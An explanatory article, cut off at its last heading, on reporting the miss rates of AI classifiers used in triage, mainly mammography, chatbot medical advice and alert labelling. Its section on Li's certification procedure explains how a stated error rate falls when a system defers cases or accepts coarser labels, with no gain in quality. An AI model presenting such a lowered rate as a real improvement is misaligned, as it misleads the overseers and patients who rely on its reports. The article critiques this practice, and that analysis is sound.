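# Reporting the Miss Rates of AI Classifiers Used for Triage and Screening

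## What does a triage classifier do, and what counts as a miss?

A triage classifier is a program that sorts incoming cases into those that need attention and those that can wait or go no further. In emergency departments, triage means deciding which patient a doctor sees first. Hospitals use classifiers to sort scans and patients' descriptions of their symptoms, airports use them on X-ray images of baggage, and AI developers use them on the messages people send to chatbots. Most of these programs learn from past cases with known outcomes. All of them make mistakes, including false alarms over harmless cases and misses. A miss, which statisticians call a false negative, occurs when the classifier labels a case negative although it has the condition sought.

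The share of cases that a classifier misses depends on where someone sets the cut-off and which cases go into the denominator. It also depends on which cases count as positive, and experts can disagree about that.

### From a score to a flag

Most classifiers compute a score for each case, flag the cases that score above a threshold, and call the rest negative. The deployer (the organisation that puts the classifier to use) sets the threshold or accepts the one the developer supplied. The operator is the person who acts on the output, such as a radiologist, nurse or security screener.

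In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) show how much the number of missed cancers depends on the threshold. They ran Mirai, an open-source model that computes a one-year breast-cancer risk score from a mammogram, on 114,229 past screening mammograms from one site. For 864 of these (0.76%), doctors had confirmed a breast cancer within 12 months. With the threshold at 0.20, Mirai classifies 85,220 mammograms as negative, including 223 of the 864 with cancer. With the threshold at 0.05, it classifies 41,127 as negative, including 49 with cancer. The model, images and scores are the same in both cases, so Mirai's miss rate can only be given for a stated threshold.

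Data from the Norwegian screening programme show a similar trade-off. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, treating every examination with a score of 1 to 5 as negative would spare radiologists from reading 55,150 of 99,489 examinations and miss 15 of the 688 cancers that screening had detected. Treating scores of 6 and 7 as negative too would spare them another 15,297 examinations and miss six more cancers.

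Chatbots that give medical advice answer in words, so evaluators sort the answers into levels of urgency. The boundary below the top level serves as a threshold.

### Four outcomes, and the figures that come from them

A case the classifier flags is a true positive if it has the condition and a false positive, or false alarm, if it does not. An unflagged case is a true negative if it does not have the condition and a false negative, or miss, if it does.

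Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 scans through a classifier. The prevalence, or share of cases that are truly positive, is 1%, so 100 scans show the condition and 9,900 do not. The classifier correctly labels 90% of the positives and 90% of the negatives.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Called negative | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

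Two of the standard figures are calculated only from the truly positive cases. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of these cases that the classifier flags, and the false-negative rate is the share it misses, or 1 minus sensitivity. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that the classifier calls negative. The remaining two figures are calculated only from the cases the classifier calls negative. Negative predictive value is the share of these that are truly negative, and the false omission rate is the share that are truly positive, or 1 minus negative predictive value.

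The right-hand column below repeats the sum with the same classifier in a clinic where 10% of the scans show the condition.

| Figure | Calculation | 1% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | true positives ÷ all positives | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% |
| False-negative rate | misses ÷ all positives | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% |
| Specificity | true negatives ÷ all negatives | 8,910 ÷ 9,900 = 90% | 8,100 ÷ 9,000 = 90% |
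| Negative predictive value | true negatives ÷ all called negative | 8,910 ÷ 8,920 = 99.89% | 8,100 ÷ 8,200 = 98.8% |
| False omission rate | misses ÷ all called negative | 10 ÷ 8,920 = 0.11% | 100 ÷ 8,200 = 1.2% |

The false-negative rate stays at 10% in both clinics, while the false omission rate rises about elevenfold. The general formula shows why. Writing π for prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity,

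false omission rate = π(1 − Se) ÷ [π(1 − Se) + (1 − π)Sp].

At 1% prevalence, the false omission rate (the share of negative results that are wrong) is 0.001 ÷ 0.892, or about 0.11%. When a condition is rare, this rate is low even for a mediocre classifier, because true negatives make up most of the denominator.

In the Mirai data with the threshold at 0.20, the 223 missed cancers give a false-negative rate of 26% (223 of 864 cancers) and a false omission rate of 0.26% (223 of 85,220 negative results). Both rates are correct, but they differ by a factor of about 100 because their denominators differ. A statement that a classifier "misses 10%" or "misses 0.1%" therefore means little unless it specifies the denominator.

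The same ambiguity turns up in tests of chatbots, where a miss is usually called under-triage, meaning advice less urgent than the case requires. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on 150 respiratory scenarios. Grok 4.1 under-triaged 13.3% of all the scenarios but 22% of the 50 high-risk ones, and ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% and 8%, respectively. Researchers have written separately about which of these figures best describes misses.

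### What happens to a missed case

Ten misses in 10,000 can mean ten late reports or ten ill people sent home, depending on what the deployer does with cases the classifier labels negative.

In prioritisation, a person still looks at every case and the classifier only changes the order. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a device category for this in radiology, and FDA's *Product Classification* describes it as software that identifies or prioritises time-sensitive images for review by clinicians. A missed case waits. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, model the wait as a queue in which radiologists read every flagged image before any unflagged one. The mean wait of a patient who has the condition is then

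W = Se × W₊ + (1 − Se) × W₋,

where W₊ is the mean wait of flagged cases and W₋ that of unflagged cases. Averaged over 82 triage devices that the FDA has cleared, sensitivity is 95% and specificity 89%. Patients with the condition gain on average: in a model clinic with one radiologist, about two minutes when the clinic is quiet and about an hour when it is fairly busy. But one in twenty of them lands in the slow queue, behind all the false alarms, and can expect to wait longer than if the hospital had no classifier at all.

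That delay can matter. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, cites a hospital deployment in which the median time to detect a brain haemorrhage fell from 512 minutes to 19. Patients whose haemorrhages the classifier misses do not get this benefit. Neither do patients with other urgent conditions that no classifier is designed to detect, which *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) treats as a drawback of triage. These patients are not strictly misses, although they wait just as long.

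A miss does less harm when the condition develops slowly. A San Francisco team used Mirai to identify high-risk women and offer them an immediate reading, according to HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* (2026). The model flagged 525 of 4,145 mammograms. Screening still found 2.3 cancers per 1,000 among the women it had not marked as high-risk, so the women with these cancers were still diagnosed but missed the chance of a same-day answer.

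Rule-out removes that protection, because the deployer clears the cases called negative without anyone looking at them. *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography* (Pedemonte, 2022) describes a rule-out device as an ordinary cancer-detection algorithm run at an extreme threshold that heavily favours sensitivity. Such a device still misses some cancers, and *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023) points out that these can include cancers the radiologist would have caught. Bernstein and colleagues could count these because radiologists had read all the mammograms at the time. Of the 223 cancers below the 0.20 threshold, radiologists had caught 141 by calling the women back for further tests and had missed the other 82. Rule-out would have turned those 141 catches into misses. Radiologists with fewer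 mammograms to read might find a few extra cancers in them, which would offset part of the loss, but nobody will know how many until someone runs the experiment.

Rule-out is already being used on real patients, not only in simulations. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports on two hospital sites where 8,391 patients with suspected skin cancer went through an autonomous pathway. The software discharged patients whose lesions it classed as benign, without review by a clinician. After exclusions, it discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other.

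When a classifier serves as a second reader, it and a person both examine the case, and either can catch what the other misses. In *AI-based software for lung nodule detection in chest X-rays* (2022), software checked chest X-rays after a radiologist had read them and sent suspicious ones back. It flagged 42% of the X-rays on which radiologists had missed a nodule, so both missed the other 58%. When another radiologist vetted the flags first, the share flagged fell to 37% because that radiologist rejected some correct flags.

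Some deployers instead use software as the second reader to save labour. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, and *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled workflows in which software replaces one of them for part of the caseload. One version cut the workload by 44% and missed one cancer that routine double reading had found. A more cautious version cut it by 37% and missed none. In both, a radiologist still reads every mammogram.

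When a classifier advises the public directly, no professional checks its answer, and a person whose emergency it misses may stay at home. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a consumer feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The test used 60 written cases in 16 variations each, and the system had to answer on a four-level scale from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department now". Of 64 responses to clear emergencies, 33 recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, a false-negative rate of 52%. That rate deserves some caution because the 64 responses come from four written cases about two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The system had no misses in 128 responses to four textbook emergencies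 such as stroke. Pooling the two sets would lower the rate to 17%.

The same product has a banner that directs people in crisis to a suicide-prevention line. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the banner never appeared for 10 of 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his state of mind, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood test results.

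### Why some misses are unavoidable

Better engineering can reduce misses, but in most real tasks it cannot eliminate them, because the scores of positive and negative cases overlap. Mirai's scores, for example, overlap at both ends. The 11,287 mammograms with the lowest scores (0.02 or less) included three cancers, and of the 137 with the highest scores (above 0.85), 77 showed no cancer within the year. To catch the three low-scoring cancers, a deployer would have to lower the threshold to the next step, 0.01, where the model would clear nobody and save no work.

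Part of the overlap arises because a classifier can only use what the image or message contains, and sometimes the sign is not there yet. Green Prophet's *AI is finding cancer tumors faster* (2026), reporting a review by radiologists in Los Angeles, describes interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening mammogram and before the next one is due. Some of these left subtle signs on the earlier image that the reader did not recognise. Others grew quickly and were not visible on it, so no threshold would have separated those women from healthy ones using that image.

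The number of misses also depends on whose reading is taken as correct. *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (2022) compared software with radiologists' original reports in Oulu, Finland. At first the software seemed to have missed 202 abnormal X-rays, but 46 of these were errors by the program that extracted the findings from the reports. A consensus reading then judged 147 of the remaining 156 to be insignificant, over-diagnosed or unremarkable, which left nine misses and a sensitivity of 99.8%. If the original reports had been taken as correct, there would have been about 17 times as many misses. Both counts are defensible, since the larger includes any abnormality that a radiologist mentioned and the smaller includes only findings that could matter to the patient.

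Misses may be even harder to define when a classifier triages by urgency. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses and physicians gave the same urgency level to only 53% of patients, with a kappa of 0.42 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The study took the physicians' level as correct, and using the nurses' level instead would have changed a classifier's miss count.

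Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) challenged the ChatGPT Health result on these grounds in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the four emergency cases to six general-purpose models. With the original prompt, which forces a single-letter answer, the models under-triaged in 17% of responses. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own style and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. However, all of those free-text "misses" recommended same-day care, which the scoring placed one level below the emergency department. Whether same-day care counts as a miss for a worsening asthma attack is a clinical judgement that was already built into the scoring. The researchers also had a physician review a sample of difficult answers without seeing the earlier verdicts. In 15 answers where the physician's label conflicted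 with the benchmark or with both automated judges, the physician's own view of the right urgency fell within the benchmark's accepted range only six times. Because these 15 were selected for disagreement, they are weak evidence of how often experts disagree in general, but they suggest that some of the recorded misses are disagreements about medicine.

### Why misses attract less notice than false alarms

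Operators discover false alarms almost at once because they check what the classifier flags. In the 10,000-scan example, they open 1,080 flagged scans and find nothing in 990 of them. The ten misses are among the 8,920 unflagged scans, and an operator checking those at random would open roughly 890, on average, for each miss found.

A triage classifier's output does not indicate which cases it has missed. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) had chatbots rate their confidence alongside each urgency level. They rated it high in 95.6% of 1,665 responses, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency. Similarly, when no crisis banner appears, the screen looks the same whether the system missed someone at risk or the person was never at risk.

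Some misses also go uncounted because they come to light too late. A missed cancer may not be diagnosed for a year or more, and then perhaps at a different hospital that has no reason to report back. Bernstein and colleagues counted only diagnoses within 12 months and only examinations with follow-up inside one health system, so a cancer diagnosed in the fourteenth month counts as a true negative in their data. For the skin-cancer pathway, HealthDay reports that false negatives were rare and that no adverse outcomes were found "within available follow-up", but how reassuring that is depends on how long the follow-up was. The 688 Norwegian cancers are only those that screening detected, so they exclude any tumour that both the radiologists and the software missed. Other misses never come to light, as when a prohibited item gets through airport screening and nothing happens on the flight, or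 a patient recovers without treatment.

The imbalance affects how staff experience an improvement. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), reviewing AI triage in emergency departments, projected that it might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. These are projections under assumed conditions, and no hospital has observed them. If they hold, staff would have to deal with each extra false alarm on shift, while a critical patient whom the old system would have missed would look like any other admission.

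## Which figure describes the misses best?

Operators rarely see a miss, so most of what they know about misses comes from a figure someone else calculated. For the ten misses in the 10,000-scan example, that figure could be 10%, 0.11% or 10 per 10,000. All three are correct, and which one is useful depends on the reader.

### Three figures for the same ten misses

The false-negative rate matters to someone who has the condition and wants to know how likely the classifier is to miss it. Developers comparing two classifiers also need this figure because it does not depend on prevalence. The false omission rate matters to a patient or doctor who has a negative result and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. The number of misses per 10,000 cases is most useful to a manager. It is the prevalence times the false-negative rate, scaled to 10,000 cases. Here, 1% × 10% gives 10 misses per 10,000,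 so a hospital that runs 50,000 scans a year should expect about 50 misses.

Easy cases can lower the last two figures. Suppose the hospital adds 10,000 scans of obviously healthy people and the classifier clears them all. It still misses the same ten patients, but the false omission rate falls to 0.05% and the misses per 10,000 fall to five, while the false-negative rate stays at 10%.

The false-negative rate can still change. Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers*, tested a classifier that searches satellite radar images for internal waves, which travel inside the ocean and leave bands of rough and smooth water on its surface. It missed 17% of the waves both when half of the test images showed one and when only 5% did. In five weeks of live use, it missed 33% of the waves in the images that experts checked. A change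 in prevalence alone cannot have caused this increase. The classifier was worse at distinguishing images with waves from those without in live use than in the tests.

Labels add to the confusion. In a review of software that reads mammograms, Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, give "false negative proportions" of 0.02% to 0.12%, depending on the threshold. A reader could easily take these for false-negative rates, but the denominator is all examinations, so they are misses per 10,000 in another form (2 to 12). The counts that the review collected from five screening studies are enough to work out all three figures:

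| Study | Cancers missed | False-negative rate | False omission rate | Misses per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 9 of 114 | 7.9% | 0.08% | 5.0 |
| Sweden | 7 of 68 | 10.3% | 0.14% | 7.3 |
| Denmark | 105 of 1,118 | 9.4% | 0.15% | 9.2 |
| Spain | 13 of 113 | 11.5% | 0.11% | 8.1 |
| Norway | 212 of 957 | 22.2% | 0.19% | 17.2 |

All five studies used versions of Transpara, a commercial program, at different thresholds. The Spanish study has a higher false-negative rate than the Danish one but fewer misses per 10,000, because cancer was rarer in the Spanish data (0.71%) than in the Danish data (0.98%).

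The German and Swedish studies also counted only cancers found at screening, which understates the software's miss rate. In the Norwegian data, Transpara missed 99 of the 752 cancers found at screening (13%) and 113 of the 205 interval cancers (55%). Leaving out the interval cancers would have lowered the reported false-negative rate from 22% to 13%.

### Why a negative predictive value of 99.8% means little

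Developers often quote the negative predictive value (100% minus the false omission rate), which is nearly always high when a disease is rare.

A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared Transpara with radiologists on 26,693 digital mammograms. The software sorts examinations into low, intermediate and elevated risk, so a deployer can flag the elevated group alone or the intermediate group as well. Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025) reports a negative predictive value of 99.8% when only the elevated group was flagged. Hall's *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (2025) reports 99.9% when both groups were flagged, the same as for the radiologists.

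A program that cleared every woman without looking at the image would have a negative predictive value of 100% minus the prevalence. The recall rates and false-alarm counts from the UCLA study imply that roughly 0.6% of the examinations, or about 160, belonged to women with cancer, so this program's negative predictive value would be about 99.4%.

| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value | Cancers missed (estimate) |
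|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 88.6% | 99.9% | 18 |
| Software, elevated risk flagged | 74.4% | 99.8% | 41 |
| Software, intermediate risk flagged too | 94.0% | 99.9% | 10 |
| Clearing everyone | 0% | 99.4% | 160 |

A useless classifier and a perfect one score 0.6 of a percentage point apart. A difference of a tenth of a point, small enough to look like rounding, separates 41 missed cancers from 10. In the Mirai data, where the prevalence was 0.76%, a classifier that cleared everyone would score 99.24%.

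One remedy is to divide the false omission rate by the prevalence. The result is the risk of a cleared patient relative to the average patient, and it equals the false-negative rate divided by the share of cases cleared. Clearing patients at random would give 100%, whatever the prevalence. When only elevated-risk examinations were flagged, Transpara missed 25.6% of the cancers and cleared 86% of the examinations, so the cleared women had about 30% of the average risk. When intermediate-risk examinations were flagged too, the figure was about 10%.

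The reverse problem appears when prevalence is high. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* applied Transpara to women whose mammograms had already led to a biopsy. Transpara's sensitivity was about 95%, close to the best UCLA figure, but 4.5% of the examinations with low scores were malignant. A doctor who applied the 99.9% figure from screening to these women would underestimate the risk after a negative result by a factor of more than 40.

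### The misses that rule-out would add

Radiologists miss cancers too, so a hospital that is considering letting software clear mammograms without a radiologist reading them needs to know how many more cancers it would miss than it does now. Neither the false-negative rate nor the ordinary false omission rate measures that difference.

Bernstein and colleagues built a framework around this comparison. It starts from the caseload reduction rate, the share of examinations that radiologists no longer have to read. Against this benefit it sets three versions of the false omission rate, all with the number of cleared examinations as the denominator:

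- The gross rate counts every cancer among the cleared examinations.
- The net rate counts only those that radiologists would have caught in ordinary practice.
- The adjusted net rate then subtracts the extra cancers that radiologists might find among the examinations they still read.

Applied to Mirai's scores for the 114,229 mammograms, the framework gives these results:

| | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.05 |
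|---|---|---|
| Caseload reduction | 75% | 36% |
| Gross false omission rate | 0.26% (223 cancers) | 0.12% (49) |
| Net false omission rate | 0.17% (141) | 0.07% (30) |
| Adjusted net rate, 30% credit | 0.14% (121) | −0.02% (−9) |

The last row needs careful reading. At the 0.20 threshold, the mammograms left for radiologists include 66 cancers they missed the first time. If they now found 30% of these, or 20, the net loss would shrink from 141 to 121. At 0.05, the remaining mammograms include 129 such cancers, and finding 30% would recover 39, more than the 30 lost. The paper rounds this small gain to zero and describes 0.05 as the threshold at which rule-out adds no misses overall.

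Bernstein and colleagues chose the 30% as an illustration rather than measuring it, and they also tried 10%, 50% and 70%. By their counts, at 0.05 radiologists would have to find 23% of the cancers they used to overlook for rule-out to break even. At 0.20 rule-out could not break even, because even if radiologists found all 66 of the cancers they used to overlook, the programme would still miss 75 more cancers than before.

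In the running example, suppose a reader would have caught seven of the ten misses. The gross rate is 10 in 8,920 (0.11%) and the net rate is 7 in 8,920 (0.08%). If the same reader would have overlooked ten of the 90 flagged patients but now finds two of those ten, the adjusted net rate is 5 in 8,920.

A Spanish trial offers some evidence on whether such a credit exists, though it used different software and a different way of working. It compared double human reading with a partly autonomous AI pathway in the same screening programme (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Among 31,301 women, the AI pathway cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 examinations, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The extra cancers found among the examinations that radiologists still read must have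 outnumbered any lost among the rest. However, the software also helped the radiologists with those readings, so their smaller reading load cannot account for the whole gain. The recall rate also rose by nearly 15%, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

A classifier's net rate looks better at a hospital with worse radiologists, because they would have caught fewer of the classifier's misses. A hospital with excellent radiologists would lose more by installing the same software, so a net rate from one site does not apply to another, even if the two have the same prevalence. The net rate is also the wrong figure for a patient, because a woman with a negative result from Mirai at the 0.20 threshold has a 0.26% chance of cancer within the year, whether or not a radiologist would have seen it.

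The net rate covers only cancers, so it also leaves out a benefit of rule-out. At the 0.20 threshold, Mirai would have cleared the mammograms of 5,803 healthy women whom radiologists had called back in ordinary practice, sparing them further tests. A deployer has to weigh those avoided tests against the 141 lost cancers, and can't do that from a false omission rate alone.

### Misses that come back every time

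Two classifiers with the same false-negative rate can differ in how much a second look helps. If a classifier misses 20% of positives at random, a second independent look reduces the share missed to 4%, and a third reduces it to 0.8%. If it misses the same 20% every time, the share stays at 20% after any number of looks.

The service that Pinelo and colleagues run depends on this difference. Its satellites pass over the same places every 12 days, and the team runs each new version of the classifier on the whole archive. The team accepts a 20% false-negative rate in exchange for fewer false alarms because it expects a later pass or a later model to catch most of the misses.

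To check, they looked at 865 confirmed waves in their development data. The version they deployed missed 173 of them at the chosen operating point. They had trained the same design five times from different random starting points, and all five versions missed the same 106 waves. Every version of every design and training recipe they had tried missed 34 waves, and moving the threshold within the range they were considering did not reduce that number.

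The researchers treat 34 of the 173 misses as a fixed floor and the rest as recoverable, which holds for a service that keeps changing its design. The result is less reassuring for a deployer that only retrains the same design, because the floor is then closer to 106 misses, or 12% of all the waves. If all other misses are random, a second look would reduce the false-negative rate from 20% to about 7% with the lower floor, but only to 13% with the higher one.

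The true floor is probably higher. Experts mostly review images that a model has scored highly, so they are unlikely to confirm a wave that every model misses.

In medicine, a person often makes the second check, and people and software can miss the same cases. In Mirai's data, radiologists missed 10% of the cancers that Mirai flagged at the 0.20 threshold (66 of 641), but 37% of those it cleared (82 of 223). If their misses had been independent of Mirai's, they would have missed about 38 of the 223. Some of these tumours were probably invisible on the image. Whatever the cause, multiplying the two miss rates gives too low a figure for the cancers that a radiologist and a classifier will both miss.

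The misses of different programs overlap less than this might suggest. Allegretto, in *Algorithms from RSNA's AI mammography challenge perform well*, reports that entries in a 2023 Radiological Society of North America competition identified different cancers and that combining entries raised sensitivity. A second program can therefore catch some of the cancers that the first one misses. A deployer can find out how many only if the developer compares the programs' misses case by case, because their separate false-negative rates don't show the overlap.

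### Lower error rates without a better classifier

A developer can also lower a stated error rate by changing which cases the classifier has to decide. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) examines this in language models that label computer-security alerts by type of attack. The system labels an alert automatically when the model's answer is clear-cut and otherwise defers it to an analyst. A statistical procedure sets the cut-off for a clear-cut answer so that the share of all alerts with a wrong automatic label should stay below a target, such as 5%.

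Li shows that this share can fall in two ways that have nothing to do with the quality of the model. The system can defer more alerts, or the evaluator can accept coarser labels as correct. The accounting is exact:

B = R + D + M.

B is the share of alerts that the model would get wrong if it had to label all of them in full detail. R is the share that the system labels automatically and gets wrong, which the certificate covers. D is the share that the system would have got wrong but hands to an analyst. M is the share whose detailed label is wrong but counts as correct because it falls into the same broad category as the right label. B is fixed for a given model, so any reduction in R raises the total of D and M by the same amount.

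A system that defers everything has an R of zero and meets any target. Li initially reported a model that did this, but 20 retrained copies failed to reproduce the behaviour. In a less extreme case, the language model Gemma-2 9B met the 5% target on one set of alerts while deferring about 90% of them. It automatically labelled only 6.3% of the alerts correctly and 3.6% incorrectly, so more than a third of the labels it gave were wrong.

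Li's errors are wrong attack types, not misses in the triage sense, but the same accounting applies. Suppose the hospital in the running example adds an "unsure" band to its classifier and sends 1,500 of the 8,920 negative scans to a radiologist. If six of the ten misses are among them, the classifier now clears 7,420 scans with four misses, and the developer can advertise a false-negative rate of 4% instead of 10%, even though the scores haven't changed. The radiologist has 1,500 more scans to read and may not spot the six patients.

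Lowering Mirai's threshold from 0.20 to 0.05 also reduces misses by having radiologists read another 44,093 mammograms. This can be a sensible use of their time, but anyone who reports the lower number of misses should also report the added workload.

Li addresses this by requiring the system to decide a minimum share of cases automatically, as well as meet the error target. If the system decides at least 80% of cases and its wrong decisions make up at most 5% of all cases, then at most 5 ÷ 80, or 6.25%, of its decisions are wrong. For rule-out, the caseload reduction rate serves the same purpose.

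Merging detailed attack types into broad categories made almost no difference in Li's own test, hiding errors on about one alert in 47,425. The effect can be large in medical triage. In the test by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, merging "same day" and "emergency department" into a single urgent category would cut the under-triage rate of the free-text answers from 50% to zero.

### Which patients the classifier misses

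Every figure so far counts a tiny, slow-growing tumour and a large, aggressive one as one miss each. The UCLA team argued that this overstates the harm. Hall reports that the cancers the software missed were commonly smaller and had not spread microscopically to the lymph nodes. The team concluded that radiologists can probably trust a low-risk result while reading mammograms in an annual screening programme. Both conditions matter, because the radiologist still looks at the image and a woman whose cancer goes unnoticed has another mammogram a year later. But several of the European programmes in the review by Zeng and colleagues invite women every two years.

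The European evidence on which tumours were missed is also less reassuring. In the Swedish study, all seven missed cancers were invasive. Three were small and of low grade, but three others measured 20 millimetres. In Norway, Transpara missed 187 of 810 invasive cancers (23%) and 25 of 147 in-situ cancers (17%), which have not grown beyond the ducts of the breast. The missed tumours tended to be smaller than the detected ones, but the software missed a somewhat larger share of invasive cancers than of in-situ ones, and the overall miss rate of 22% does not show this difference.

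Calculating these percentages required the number of cancers of each type that were detected, as well as the number missed. Lists of misses often omit the number detected. In Sweden, six of the seven women whose cancers the software missed had dense breasts. This suggests that the software is weaker at detecting cancer in dense breasts, but confirming it would require knowing how many of the 61 women whose cancers it found also had dense breasts.

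An overall false-negative rate is an average over groups, weighted by how many positives each group contributes. In the running example, suppose 20 of the 100 patients with the condition have dense tissue and the classifier misses six of them, while it misses four of the other 80. The overall rate is still 10%, but it is 30% for patients with dense tissue and 5% for the rest. If the classifier is used at a clinic where most patients have dense tissue, its overall rate will rise sharply even though its rate within each group is unchanged.

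The UCLA study may be an example of this. With intermediate-risk examinations flagged, Transpara missed 6% of cancers on ordinary digital mammograms and 10.8% on tomosynthesis, which combines X-ray images from several angles. The negative predictive values were 99.9% and 99.8%. The difference in miss rates may be due to chance, since the tomosynthesis group had only 4,824 examinations and therefore few cancers. A subgroup rate is of little use without a confidence interval. Bernstein and colleagues did not break their results down by age or breast density, which they list as a limitation.

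### The smallest useful set

Five counts, all taken at one stated threshold, are enough to calculate every rate discussed here except the adjusted net rate. Developers could report them in a few lines.

| Count | Running example | Mirai at 0.20 | Mirai at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 10,000 | 114,229 | 114,229 |
| Cases with the condition | 100 | 864 | 864 |
| Cases cleared with no human look | 8,920 | 85,220 | 41,127 |
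| Misses among the cleared cases | 10 | 223 | 49 |
| Misses that readers would have caught | 7 | 141 | 30 |

Besides the false-negative and false omission rates, the counts give the caseload reduction and the prevalence. The caseload reduction shows whether a developer achieved a low miss rate by deferring cases, and the prevalence shows how a program that clears everyone would score. In prioritisation, nobody clears a case unread, so the third row becomes the number of cases sent to the slow queue and the last row is dropped.

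A note with the counts should explain how the evaluators decided who had the condition and how long they followed the patients. The second and fourth counts should also be broken down by severity and by the patient groups the deployer serves. If the deployer relies on a later scan or a retrained model to catch what this classifier misses, it also needs to know how many of the misses every retrained version repeats.

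With these counts, a deployer can replace the developer's prevalence with its own. If 0.5% of the women at a clinic have cancer and the clinic uses Mirai at the 0.20 threshold, it should expect to miss about 13 cancers per 10,000 mammograms (0.5% × 26%). This assumes that its patients' cancers are about as hard to detect as those in the test data.

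## How are missed cases found when negatives are not checked?

The number of misses among the cleared cases is the hardest of those five counts to get. A developer can count how many scans a classifier flagged and how many it cleared. But someone has to examine the cleared patients to find out how many had the condition, and the purpose of clearing cases is to spare people that work.

### When only flagged cases get the definitive test

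Suppose the hospital in the running example gives the definitive test, such as a biopsy, only to the 1,080 patients its classifier flagged. The test confirms the condition in 90 of them. Nobody tests the other 8,920, so the ten patients the classifier missed count as healthy. In the hospital's records, the classifier found all 90 positives, a sensitivity of 100%. Statisticians call this error verification bias.

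Testing a few of the negatives does not remove the bias if the evaluator pools all the results. If the hospital tests one cleared patient in ten, it should find one miss, and sensitivity appears to be 90 ÷ 91, or 98.9%. Specificity appears too low, at 47% instead of 90%, because the tested patients include all 990 false alarms but only 891 of the 8,910 true negatives.

Breast-screening studies that leave out interval cancers have the same bias, as the Norwegian data on Transpara showed. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* describes another Norwegian sample, with 1,254 cancers. Software gave its top score of 10 to 92.7% of the screen-detected cancers but only 40% of the interval cancers. If a deployer flagged only that score, the false-negative rate would be 7% without the interval cancers and 20% with them.

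The bias also distorts comparisons between software and people. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* covers 249,402 screenings in southern Denmark, where two radiologists read each mammogram. The researchers set one of the software's thresholds so that its sensitivity matched that of the first readers. Of the 2,033 cancers, the software then flagged 1,292 and the first readers flagged 1,291. The first readers flagged more of the cancers detected by screening (1,252 against 1,166), while the software flagged more of the interval cancers (126 against 39). An evaluator who counted only the cancers detected by screening would have put the first readers' sensitivity at 85% and the software's at 79%, and concluded that the radiologists were better.

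### The Begg and Greenes correction

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It needs definitive tests on at least some of the cleared cases. The evaluator works out how common the condition is among the tested cases in each group, flagged and cleared, and then applies that share to everyone in the group:

sensitivity = q₊n₊ ÷ (q₊n₊ + q₋n₋).

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of flagged and cleared cases, and q₊ and q₋ are the shares of tested cases in each group that have the condition. In the example, q₊ is 90 ÷ 1,080 and q₋ is 1 ÷ 892. One miss among the 892 tested negatives scales up to ten among all 8,920, so the sensitivity returns to 90 ÷ 100.

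| Negatives tested | Misses found | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| One in ten, results pooled | 1 | 98.9% | 47% |
| One in ten, corrected | 1, scaled up to 10 | 90% | 90% |
| All | 10 | 90% | 90% |

The correction assumes that, within each group, the decision to test a patient is unrelated to whether the patient has the condition. This is often untrue in hospitals, because doctors order tests for people who look ill. Suppose doctors at the example hospital test 446 cleared patients, one in twenty, because of worrying symptoms, and find six of the ten misses. The formula treats those 446 as typical of all cleared patients, so it scales the six misses up to 120 and gives a sensitivity of 43%. The pooled figure, 90 ÷ 96 or 94%, is much closer to the true 90%.

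An evaluator who knows which patients had symptoms can apply the formula separately to those with and without them, but only if the hospital also tested some patients without symptoms. If it tested none, the records contain no information about the four remaining misses, so no formula can estimate them.

### Auditing a random sample of negatives

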